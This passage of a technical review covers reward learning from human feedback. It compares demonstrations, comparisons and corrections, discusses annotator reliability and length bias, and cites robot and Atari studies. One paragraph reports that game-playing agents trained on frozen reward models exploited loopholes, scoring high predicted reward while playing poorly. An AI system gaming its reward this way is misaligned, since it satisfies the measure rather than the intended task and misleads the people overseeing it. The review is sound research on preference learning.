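*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest test of choosing between kinds of feedback. Its simulated robot could request a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a good-or-bad mark. The four tasks were estimating a hidden set of weights, controlling a simple dynamical system, landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza. According to Callaghan's thesis on the same system, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023), the robot asked 20 questions in each of 10 runs, and a program checked its behaviour in 10 test situations after every question.

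When all kinds of questions had the same cost, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in three of the four tasks, though it occasionally returned to demonstrations in the spacecraft task. In the weights task, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons. Fitzgerald and colleagues then set costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a mark. With these costs, the robot used a wider mix of questions and asked for many more marks, at the start in some tasks and later in others.

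On average across the tasks, the flexible robot learned better than robots limited to one kind of feedback. It also beat a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. That schedule used volume removal to select comparisons, so some of the advantage may come from better questions rather than from choosing between kinds of feedback. The flexible robot's lead was clearest when it had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from that position would nearly repeat the first, so the robot gained more by switching to another kind of feedback. Similarly, an annotator who summarises the same Reddit post twice would presumably write nearly the same summary.

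Fitzgerald and colleagues divide the gain by the logarithm of the cost, which is unusual and greatly understates high costs. In the beach example, if a comparison costs 10, a demonstration could cost up to 152 and still beat the choice between A and D. Dividing by the cost itself would lower that limit to 22. The result also depends on the unit of cost. A demonstration at 20 counts as 1.86 times as costly as a mark at 5, but the ratio falls to 1.24 if the developer converts both costs from minutes to seconds. Developers who borrow the method should probably divide by the cost itself.

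The simulated teachers in these experiments also answered perfectly, and the robot assumed the same high reliability for every kind of feedback. The ranking could easily change with real people. It could also change if the robot represented rewards differently, because Callaghan found that the representation affected how often the robot chose each kind of feedback.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, add the chance that the person won't answer at all. Their robot tries to learn which of its actions have harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. It first decides where to ask. It groups similar situations together and takes more samples from groups where recent feedback showed that its beliefs were wrong. Then it decides how to ask, using a score for each format that combines the information gained from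 it so far, its cost and the probability that the person will provide it. A bonus for rarely used formats keeps the robot from settling too early. (The printed formula divides by the information gain, though the text describes maximising it.)

The formats include approval of single actions, corrections, rankings of two actions, demonstrated actions and the person's gaze. Some have a version in which the person also says how severe the harm is. In four simulated environments, the method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, which included always choosing the lowest-cost format and always choosing the one the person was most likely to provide. In a navigation task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties in advance.

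Anand and Saisubramanian also tried fixed pairs of formats in both orders. Demonstrated actions worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task with a small budget, but after them in the vase task. They conclude that developers often can't work out the right order beforehand, which supports letting the learner choose as it goes. But their robot starts with a correct model of the person's costs and willingness to answer. They simulated the feedback in three of the four environments and took it from recordings of people playing an Atari game in the fourth. They leave to future work tests with people who answer the robot's questions directly.

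### What greedy selection misses

All the methods so far are greedy, meaning they choose the best next question without considering the questions that might follow. Bıyık and colleagues do this because finding the best sequence of questions, where each can depend on earlier answers, is computationally intractable in general. Greedy selection often works well, but it can go wrong in at least three ways.

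Several answers together may change a decision when a single answer can't. In the beach example, after the annotator has written A, a single choice between D and E has no value. But if three annotators with the same goal all picked E, the best summary to write would change from A to E. A developer who checked the value of one answer at a time would never ask for the first one.

Greedy selection also undervalues questions whose answers help the developer choose what to ask next. Suppose an annotator cares about exactly one of four things: the bicycles, the festival, the nervous tone or the humour. The developer can ask whether details or tone matter more, and the annotator will answer correctly 90% of the time. The developer can also show two summaries that differ only in which detail they include, or two that differ only in tone. If the summaries differ only in something the annotator doesn't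 care about, the annotator will pick at random.

The general question yields 0.53 bits and each specific one 0.5. If every question costs the equivalent of 0.6 bits, none is worth asking under the stopping rule. But if the annotator answers the general question by saying that details matter, the question about details then yields 0.9 bits, and the same holds for tone. Stopping is therefore a mistake, because the general question and the matching specific one together yield 1.43 bits at a cost of 1.2.

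The stopping theorem has this gap because the proof by Bıyık and colleagues covers only sequences of questions fixed in advance, and the information gain from any fixed pair in this example is indeed less than the pair's cost. They acknowledge the underlying problem elsewhere, noting that information gain is not "adaptive submodular", which means that a question can become more useful after an earlier answer. The stopping rule is still a sensible default, but developers have reason to be wary of it early on, when a broad question could make later ones much more precise.

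The third problem is that greedy rules don't account for how often the system will use what it learns. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for a robot that sorts a known series of objects into bins. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask for a demonstration of a new skill, ask which grip or bin the person prefers, or hand the object to the person. The preference questions offer all the options at once, not just two.

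Facility location is a standard problem in operations research in which a company chooses which warehouses to open so that it can serve all its customers at the lowest total cost. In this version, skills are the warehouses and objects are the customers. A person demonstrates a skill once, and the robot can then use it on every similar object that appears later. In the middle of three cost settings, a demonstration costs 100, a preference question 20, a robot attempt 10 and human sorting 80. Teaching the robot therefore costs more than human sorting for an object that appears once (130 versus 80), but less for one that appears twice (140 versus 160).

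The robot asks a preference question only if the question's cost plus the expected cost of the plan after the answer is no more than the cost of the current plan. That is the same as asking only when the value of information covers the cost. Vats and colleagues compared their planner with one that asked about preferences whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, and with one based on information gain. These are the averages over 30 simulated series of 15 objects, in the middle cost setting:

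| Planner | Demonstrations | Preference questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 4.1 | 4.1 | 840 |
| Confidence threshold | 4.2 | 6.9 | 893 |
| Information gain | 6.9 | 6.9 | 974 |

The confidence-threshold planner asked about preferences for objects that the robot was going to hand over anyway. The information-gain planner handed nothing over and had the robot learn every skill and preference, even for objects that appeared only once. When demonstrations had a low cost, all the planners had the same total cost because learning everything was a reasonable plan. When demonstrations had a high cost, the facility-location planner asked for 0.4 on average, with a total cost of 1,158, while the information-gain planner asked for 4.2, with a total cost of 1,310.

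Vats and colleagues also ran five series of 20 objects on a real conveyor belt. In the four series without a teaching failure, their planner averaged 1.5 preference questions and a cost of 870, compared with 14 questions and a cost of 1,075 for the confidence-threshold planner. In the fifth, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a shiny white mug. After one demonstration, their planner stopped requesting lessons and assigned the mugs to the person, while the threshold planner kept requesting more lessons.

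The planner requires that the upcoming tasks be known in advance and that a single answer settle a preference permanently. Neither condition holds for a developer of a chat assistant, but they may have a rough idea of how often users ask for summaries or legal advice, and could use that to decide which demonstrations are worth buying.

### Applying the rules to language models

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) study how a language model can decide when to ask clarifying questions while helping someone, rather than during training. The model weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it imposes on the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and scored up to 1.36 utility points higher where questions imposed a lot of effort.

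*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether models ask for facts that matter. A simulated planning task hides some facts from the model, and an optimisation program calculates how much worse the plan could be without each one. The test also includes control facts that leave the best plan unchanged. A model that asks about those collects information with no value, like the developer who asks about D and E after the annotator has written A.

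In training, most of the effort has gone into choosing which pairs of responses to show annotators. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes an early approach that trains several reward models and picks the pairs they disagree about most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, lists other criteria, including the variance of the estimated reward difference, the entropy of the predicted answer and expected information gain. Entropy alone is just the first term of the information-gain formula, so it shares volume removal's flaw of giving two identical responses the top score. The variance of the reward difference avoids this, because identical responses always have a difference of zero. The review also describes methods that choose which annotator to ask, since some annotators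 are more informative than others.

The main difficulty is keeping track of uncertainty. In the beach example, the developer can list all three goals and update each one by hand. A reward model for text is a large neural network, and calculating information gain requires sampling from the many networks that would fit the answers so far. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues to neural reward models and focuses on this sampling step. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead uses a rule from the statistical design of experiments. Its guarantee on the number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

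These training methods all select which comparison to request. Choosing between a comparison and a demonstration would be harder, because the developer would have to average over every response an annotator might write. The developer could approximate that average by sampling responses from the current model, but the estimate would leave out whatever the model never produces, which may be what a demonstration would add.

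## Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons

A developer can fix the order of questions in advance, usually demonstrations first and then comparisons, instead of calculating the best kind of question at every step. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced a method for robots that uses this order, called DemPref, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Bıyık and colleagues later extended it and offered a proof that demonstrations should come first. Both papers are based on the idea that a demonstration gives a rough picture of everything the person wants, while a comparison accurately settles one detail.

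### How DemPref works

DemPref treats the reward for a robot's movement as a weighted sum:

r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the movement from start to finish, Φ(ξ) lists its features, and the weights w measure how much the person cares about each feature. In one task, a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) reaches for a goal. The features are the gripper's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from a box. The designers supply the features, so the robot only has to learn the weights.

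At the start, the robot treats all weights up to a fixed overall size as equally likely. A person then steers the arm through the task, and the robot updates its belief to

P(w | D) ∝ exp( β · w · Σ Φ(ξ) ) · P(w)

where D stands for the demonstrations and the sum runs over them. Next, the robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It multiplies the probability of each possible w by the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's answer, and uses the new belief to choose the next pair. Palan and colleagues chose pairs by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues switched to information gain and added their stopping rule.

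Palan and colleagues set β at 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, which fits their view that people compare movements much more reliably than they steer a robot arm. The low value for demonstrations also keeps the initial belief broad, so a few comparisons can overturn it.

They also tried keeping the demonstration in use during the second stage. The person ranks it against two new movements, and the top-ranked of the three carries over to the next question, so every question contains at least one reasonable option. In a simulated driving task with a poor demonstration, it took well over 25 ordinary questions to teach the robot as much as ten of these. With a good demonstration, it took about 20. Some of the gain may come from having the person rank three movements, which reveals more than choosing between two.

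### The missing normalising term

DemPref's update leaves out the choice model's normalising term. The full model, which Jeon and colleagues use, divides exp( β · w · Φ(ξ) ) by the sum of the same expression over every movement that the person could have demonstrated. This sum generally varies with the weights, so leaving it out can distort the update.

The full formula favours weights under which the demonstration scores higher than the alternatives, while the shortened one, which omits the normalising term, favours weights under which the demonstration scores highly, even if the alternatives score just as highly. In the beach-date example the difference is small. After the annotator writes summary A, the probability that the goal is coverage is 83.4% under the full formula and 84.4% under the shortened one. But if the developer had scored coverage from 10 to 13 instead of from 0 to 3, the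 shortened formula would put that probability above 99.9% whichever of the six summaries the annotator wrote. The full formula would give the same results as before, because the extra ten points cancel.

Robot features can easily cause this problem. A distance is never negative, so if designers use plain distances as features, every demonstration will favour weights that treat distance as desirable. The robot will tend to keep away from the box, but also from the goal. A better demonstration weakens the tendency to avoid the goal without reversing it. Extra demonstrations strengthen it, because the belief narrows around the demonstrations' own features and not around the weights that best explain them.

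When β is small, subtracting from each feature its average over all possible movements almost restores the missing term. Comparisons don't have this problem because their formula includes both options, so they can also correct some of the error it causes.

### The proof that demonstrations should come first

The theorem of Bıyık and colleagues is that demonstrations followed by chosen comparisons yield at least as much expected information as the reverse order. Write I(w; D) for the expected information gain from the demonstrations. Let q* be the answers to comparisons that the robot chooses after seeing the demonstrations, and q̃ the answers to comparisons that it chooses without them. The totals are

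Demonstrations first: I(w; D) + I(w; q* | D)

Comparisons first: I(w; q̃) + I(w; D | q̃) = I(w; D) + I(w; q̃ | D)

where the bar means "given what the robot has already learned from". The second line contains the main idea. The person would give the same demonstrations at either time, and the total information in a body of evidence doesn't depend on which part the robot reads first. Late demonstrations do add less, because the comparisons have already revealed some of the same things, but the total stays the same. I(w; D) therefore appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves one inequality to prove:

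I(w; q* | D) ≥ I(w; q̃ | D)

On both sides, the robot ends up with the demonstrations and the answers. The only difference is that on the left it could use the demonstrations to choose its questions.

The beach-date example shows why that helps. Before any feedback, the most informative comparison is between A and C, which yields 0.44 bits. Once the annotator has written A, that comparison would yield only 0.09 bits, while one between A and E would yield 0.21. Averaged over all six possible demonstrations, a demonstration followed by the best comparison yields 0.83 bits, compared with 0.76 for the comparison between A and C followed by a demonstration.

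For a single comparison, the inequality follows immediately because q* is the answer to the best question available given the demonstrations. It also holds for a sequence of comparisons if the robot plans the whole sequence optimally, since the robot could always ignore the demonstrations and ask what it would have asked without them. But DemPref chooses questions greedily, and the proof assumes that the individually best questions form the best sequence.

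A small example shows that this step can fail. Suppose the developer wants to know whether an annotator wants a summary to mention the bicycles and whether they want it to mention the festival. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independent of the other. A wanted detail adds 2 points of reward, and an unwanted one subtracts 1. A summary can include neither detail, either one, or both, which makes four possible summaries. The annotator always picks the better summary in a comparison but is less careful when writing one, including a wanted detail 80% of the time and an unwanted one 33% of the time (β is 0.69). The developer can collect at most one demonstration and two comparisons.

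If the comparisons come first, greedy selection picks a question about one detail and then a question about the other. Each answer gives the developer one bit, so the developer has already learned everything before the demonstration, which adds nothing.

If the demonstration comes first, there is a 19% chance that it mentions neither detail. Each detail is then probably unwanted, so asking about one of them would yield only 0.78 bits. Comparing a summary that has both details with one that has neither would yield 0.98 bits, because the annotator will pick the fuller summary if they want at least one detail. Greedy selection therefore chooses this broader comparison. If the annotator picks the fuller summary, three possibilities remain, and one more comparison can't always separate them. On average, the broader comparison and its follow-up leave 0.18 bits of uncertainty, while asking about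 each detail separately would leave none. Averaged over all possible demonstrations, starting with the demonstration yields 1.97 bits, compared with 2 bits for starting with the comparisons.

So the theorem isn't strictly true of the greedy method it describes. The loss here is tiny, though, and there is still a good reason for the order. Someone choosing questions should usually look first at the evidence available without asking any.

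### Conditions that could change the order

The theorem also depends on demonstrations being passive, meaning that the robot doesn't influence what the person demonstrates. If a developer can choose which Reddit posts annotators summarise, the demonstrations are no longer passive, and a better prior would help with that choice too. For example, comparisons might show that the annotators' goals are clear for posts about dating but not for posts about legal trouble, and the developer could then request demonstrations for the legal posts. Bıyık and colleagues accept that with several active sources, the best order may depend on how informative and how costly each one is.

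In the theorem, the available questions also stay the same. But training a language model on demonstrations changes the outputs that people can later compare, which is a separate reason to start with demonstrations.

Finally, the belief after the demonstrations has to be correct, and DemPref's is already inexact because of the missing normalising term. People can also make it wrong by demonstrating some things carefully and neglecting others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot concludes that the person's distance hardly matters, and it uses its early comparisons to correct that mistake.

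They edit the prior before asking for any comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the demonstrator handled well, forgets what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. In two simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each, this improved reward by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%.

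In a study with 12 people, the edited prior again helped, as did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features there. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself and sometimes discarded good information about a feature that the demonstrator had handled well.

A missing feature is harder to fix. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a test in which 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. When DemPref lacked one of the three features that mattered, it got worse with each additional comparison, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. Refinement only works if the robot can represent the features the person cares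 about. If demonstrators are unreliable enough, it can even be better to start with comparisons.

### Tests on simulated and physical robots

Bıyık and colleagues tested the value of an initial demonstration in simulated driving, a lunar landing game and the Fetch reaching task. They measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. To match one demonstration plus ten comparisons, a robot with no demonstrations needed about 30 comparisons for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching. (They describe runs of 25 comparisons, so the two higher figures presumably come from longer runs or extrapolation.)

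Three demonstrations were clearly better than one for landing and better early on for driving, but worse for reaching. The paper attributes the reaching result to lower-quality demonstrations, since the Fetch arm is hard to control. But a planning program produced the demonstrations, so human clumsiness can't be the cause. The missing normalising term could also have contributed, because without it three demonstrations can make a robot more confident in the wrong weights.

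The researchers tested the effect of order on the same reaching and driving tasks, a task in which a robot tosses an object into a basket, and a simple dynamical system. One simulated robot received a demonstration and then asked for up to 15 comparisons. Another asked for comparisons first, and the researchers checked what it would have learned if the demonstration had come after each one. A third never received a demonstration. Over 100 random reward functions, the demonstration-first robot did consistently but only slightly better than the comparison-first robot. The robot without a demonstration did far worse than both, especially after only a few comparisons.

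Having a demonstration therefore mattered much more than when it was given. The researchers used only one because the gap between the two orders would have been very small with more. They also chose the best movement from a large collection as the demonstration, which favors the demonstration-first order more than a demonstration from a real person using a keyboard would.

In one study, 15 people trained a physical Fetch robot once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Simulations had suggested that these amounts would teach the robot about equally well. Participants then watched each version of the robot work in a changed layout. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref version did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find DemPref significantly easier to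 use.

Many of the robots that learned only from demonstrations never reached for the goal, because they had learned to put avoiding the box above almost everything else. Palan and colleagues blame the choice of features and the lack of variety in the training layouts. If the demonstration-only method also lacked the normalising term and used plain distances, that would have made this failure more likely. Either way, the study supports adding comparisons after a demonstration, but it can't show whether the order matters, since nobody trained a robot with comparisons first.

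In their grid-world test, Jeon and colleagues let the learner choose whether each question would ask for a demonstration between two points or a comparison of two paths. They built eight 25-by-25 grids, each square with its own colour, and defined reward as a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values along a path. The learner asked ten questions on four of the grids, and the researchers tested it on the other four, averaging the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, but comparisons became the better choice later.

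One would expect this from a simulated person who never makes mistakes. Demonstrations rule out the most reward functions at first. But soon the remaining functions mostly have the same best paths, and only a comparison between suboptimal paths can distinguish them.

This result goes beyond the theorem in one respect, because the learner chose which demonstrations to request and demonstrations were still more useful than comparisons early on. But both kinds of feedback cost the same. If a demonstration had cost as much as five comparisons, the learner might well have started with comparisons.

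### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the same order to neural networks that learn to play from the screen. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each of nine games. The network first learned to imitate these recordings, then played by itself. An annotator, in most experiments a program with access to the game's score, compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a reward model learned from the choices. Reinforcement learning followed, and the annotator compared new clips as the network improved. The largest set had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them made before reinforcement learning began.

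Here, unlike in DemPref, demonstrations mainly bring the network to parts of the game worth comparing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. A network that starts from scratch produces clip after clip in which nothing happens, so an annotator has little basis for comparing them. With comparisons alone, the network made no progress in that game or in *Private Eye*. Demonstrations also helped greatly in *Hero* and *Q\*bert*. In *Q\*bert*, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations beat 6,800 without them. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single round, brought much of the benefit.

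The results were less favourable in the other five games. Demonstrations made no significant difference in *Beamrider*, *Breakout* and *Pong*, and may have hurt performance in *Seaquest*. They clearly hurt it in *Enduro*, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points. A network trained on the full set of comparisons without demonstrations scored about 1,600, while one that also used demonstrations scored about 1,200. Poor demonstrations weren't always harmful. The expert usually lost at *Pong*, but the network learned to win easily with or without the demonstrations.

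The trouble in *Enduro* arose partly because the network never stopped imitating the expert. Ibarz and colleagues kept the demonstrations in the training data throughout and penalized the network for departing from the expert's moves. Gradually removing the penalty improved performance in *Enduro* but hurt it in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. A developer therefore has to decide how long demonstrations should influence training as well as when to collect them, and the answer depends on how good the demonstrator is.

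Adding comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except *Private Eye*, where it seriously damaged performance. The researchers fixed this by generating extra comparisons automatically, pairing clips of the network's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the expert's clip as better. This also helped in *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it hurt in *Breakout*, because the expert had never used the game's best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* goes further, with a single framework for learning from both demonstrations and comparisons, even when the demonstrations are imperfect.

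At normal playing speed, the recorded demonstrations ran from about 12 minutes for *Breakout* to 84 minutes for *Q\*bert*, while 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They didn't try collecting comparisons first and demonstrations later, so the experiment is more direct evidence for combining the two than for starting with demonstrations.

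To test whether the comparisons could stop early, they froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new networks on them. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new networks learned to exploit loopholes that gave them a high predicted reward but a poor score. When comparisons continued during training, annotators could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

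### Using demonstrations to limit the search

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) provides a theory for cases like Atari, where demonstrations shape the policy itself. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, learns a policy by imitation and defines a region around it that should contain the expert's policy with high probability. It then uses comparisons to search only within that region. The region's size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve it.

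They use this to limit the total regret over T rounds of comparisons:

regret ≤ Õ( √T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ) )

The Õ notation omits constants and slowly growing factors. γ is the probability of the least likely combination of situation and action that the expert ever produces at any step. A small γ weakens the guarantee because a few demonstrations may miss something the expert does only occasionally. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

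That last result is less surprising given that Macuglia and colleagues assume the expert already behaves optimally under the reward function that the comparisons reveal. With unlimited demonstrations from such an expert, imitation alone would be enough. BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or comparisons alone in four simulated tasks, but its advantage shrank when the demonstrations were worse.

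BRIDGE's hard boundary is also riskier than DemPref's prior. DemPref never rules out any weights, so enough comparisons can overcome a misleading demonstration. In BRIDGE, a boundary that is too tight can exclude the best policy, and later comparisons can't bring it back. This could easily happen with a demonstrator like the *Enduro* expert.

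## Annotator error and bias in each kind of feedback

As the *Enduro* expert showed, a developer can't assume that feedback is good. Some errors are random, as when a tired annotator writes a weaker summary than usual. Others are systematic, as when most annotators favour the longer of two answers. The rationality coefficient β describes random error reasonably well, and random errors tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates. Systematic errors don't, so more feedback of the same kind only increases the learner's confidence in a wrong conclusion.

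### When comparisons reveal more than demonstrations

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, calculated how much a robot in a grid of coloured tiles would learn from the best available demonstration, comparison or emergency stop. The simulated person had the same rationality level, β, for all three. Demonstrations, in which the person chooses from every possible route instead of just two, taught the robot the most when the person was reliable, but comparisons taught it more than demonstrations did when β was low.

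Many possible demonstrations reveal little about the goal. A reliable person avoids them, but an unreliable one often picks them because there are so many. In a comparison, the developer can leave these uninformative options out.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a toy case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an annotator cares only about a summary's length or only about its tone, and wants it to be short, detailed, nervous or calm. The developer doesn't know which of these four goals the annotator has and considers them equally likely, so the developer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The annotator could write any of 44 summaries, made up of one extreme and ten mild versions for each goal. If the goal is a short summary, the very short one earns 2 points, each mildly short one 1, each mildly detailed one −1 and the very detailed one −2. The 22 summaries that vary in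 tone earn 0.5 each.

At β = 0.5, an annotator who wants a short summary writes the very short one only 5% of the time. They write one of the tone summaries 52% of the time, and the developer can't learn from those what length they want. If the developer instead asks them to choose between the very short summary and the very detailed one, they pick the very short one 88% of the time.

| β | Chance of writing the best summary | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from "very short or very detailed?" (bits) |
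|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 93% | 1.93 | 0.50 |

At β = 5, the developer could ask a better question by comparing the very short summary with the very nervous one. That comparison yields almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, but the demonstration still yields nearly twice as much.

The crossover depends on what the developer already knows about the annotator's preferences. If the developer knows that the annotator cares about length, the comparison is better at every β. If the annotator might care about any of a hundred things, most comparisons would concern something the annotator doesn't care about, so a demonstration would probably be better, even from someone fairly careless.

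The order also reverses in the beach-date example. The demonstration gave slightly more information than the choice between A and C at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 the comparison gives more, 0.17 bits to 0.14. These reversals are consistent with the theorem that demonstrations should come first, because it assumes that the developer will collect both kinds. They matter when a developer is deciding which kind to request. In practice, β will often be lower for demonstrations, which favours comparisons further, because writing a summary or steering a robot is harder than choosing between two results.

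### Overestimating how reliable people are

A learner has to assume some value of β, which can differ from the person's real one. Many earlier methods simply set it to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues prove that overestimating β is the more dangerous mistake. If the person never errs, the true reward function is always among those that best explain their choices, whatever β the learner assumes. But suppose the person makes a choice c that falls short of the best option by some gap in reward. Then, under the true reward function r\*, the learner considers that choice very unlikely:

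P(c | r\*, β) ≤ exp( −β · gap )

For a gap of one point, the limit is 0.37 if the learner assumes β = 1, but 0.00005 if it assumes β = 10. A single mistake by the annotator can lead an overconfident learner to assign almost no probability to the truth. Suppose an annotator who wants coverage is in a hurry and writes summary E ("Beach date. Terrified. Help!"). The probability of coverage falls from 33.3% to 18.5% if the assumed β is 0.5, to 9.9% if it is 1, and to 2.4% if it is 2.

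In simulations, overestimating β clearly increased regret, while underestimating it did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side. This advice is sensible for interpreting answers, but a learner that underestimates the reliability of one kind of feedback may fail to ask for it.

They show this with a simulated person whose β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The robot either knew these values or assumed 1 throughout, and its assumption could differ between choosing questions and interpreting answers. In this simulation, the right values mattered more for choosing questions than for interpreting answers, because a robot that assumed 1 underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

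In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, but the robot assumed β = 10 for every kind when the real values were all 1 or lower. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, so its choice of questions did less harm than trusting the answers too much. When comparisons were the most reliable and the robot assumed β = 10, poor choice of questions and too much trust in the answers both did harm.

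### Calibrating β with a known goal

A developer can estimate β by asking people to give feedback according to a known reward function. Ghosal and colleagues did this with a simulated person and chose the β that made the feedback most likely. With four known reward functions and five answers for each, the estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average. Using these estimates, the robot learned unknown reward functions almost as well as if it had known the true β.

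Calibrating β also helped with some biases that β doesn't properly describe. One simulated person was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means behaviour no better than random, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the calibrated β, and 0.05 when the robot had an exact model of both biases.

The team also ran a study in which seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons for five known reward functions. The team calibrated β on four of these functions and tested it on the fifth. Calibration significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped more when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, where participants were already close to perfect.

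The demonstrations were hard by design, though. The marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the participant didn't press a key. For comparisons, participants could take as long as they liked and saw a count of the tiles on each route. They also all gave demonstrations first, so practice might explain some of the difference. The study is good evidence that calibration helps when one kind of feedback is much harder to give, but it doesn't show how much less reliable demonstrations usually are.

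An annotation project could try something similar by asking people to judge summaries by a written rule for which the developer already knows the right answers, such as how many details of the post each summary includes. It is less clear whether the resulting β would apply when people judge by their own tastes. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on people adopting a reward function they are given.

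### Demonstrations: people don't always do what they want

Calibration can't fix a demonstration that is consistent but shows the wrong thing. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. The students came back later as passengers and rated four driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

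Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). In each of the four test tasks, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but about half or more were wrong about which style that was. A car that copied these drivers would probably have been too aggressive for them, and further demonstrations would have reinforced that style.

The gap between how the students drove and the style they later chose was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others the students drove more defensively than the style they chose. So a developer couldn't fix the demonstrations by making every car a little more cautious. The simulator didn't move, which may have made speed harder to feel, and the students had to choose from four styles, which might not have included the one they wanted.

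Basu and colleagues connect their result with an older finding that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. People can also misjudge risks. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimate or underestimate the chance of a good outcome, and calibrating β brought no improvement for these simulated people. The best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next, and when the bias was strong, no reward function explained the behaviour well. This kind of bias shouldn't affect a comparison between two finished routes, because the person can see what happened instead of having to predict it.

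The equivalent for text would be a person who writes differently from how they want an assistant to write. The young man's summary of his beach date, for instance, may have been vague because he wanted people to open the post. That is only a guess, but it is one reason to ask demonstrators to write for the system's purpose instead of collecting text they wrote for their own. (A demonstrator may also simply lack skill, which limits how far imitation can take a system.)

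### Comparisons: length and formatting

People comparing answers from language models tend to prefer the longer one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, analysed 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators in the public dataset MultiPref. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds 0.99). Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, had almost the same advantage over plain ones (log-odds 0.98).

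Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these judgments lengthened a small model's answers by an average of 96 tokens, from 289, and a larger model's by 68. It barely changed how often either model used Markdown. So a developer can't predict from the size of a preference in the data how strongly the trained model will show it.

Longer answers may also really be better, and the votes can't settle how much of their advantage is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove this by adding a bias term to the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that annotator k prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

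P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ( r(y₁) + θₖ · δ(y₁) − r(y₂) − θₖ · δ(y₂) )

where δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards long answers. Suppose the developer adds 0.5 to the reward of every long answer and subtracts 0.5 from every annotator's θₖ. All the probabilities stay exactly the same. The votes can show that one annotator likes length more than another, but not whether all of them like it too much. Collecting more votes from the same people wouldn't help.

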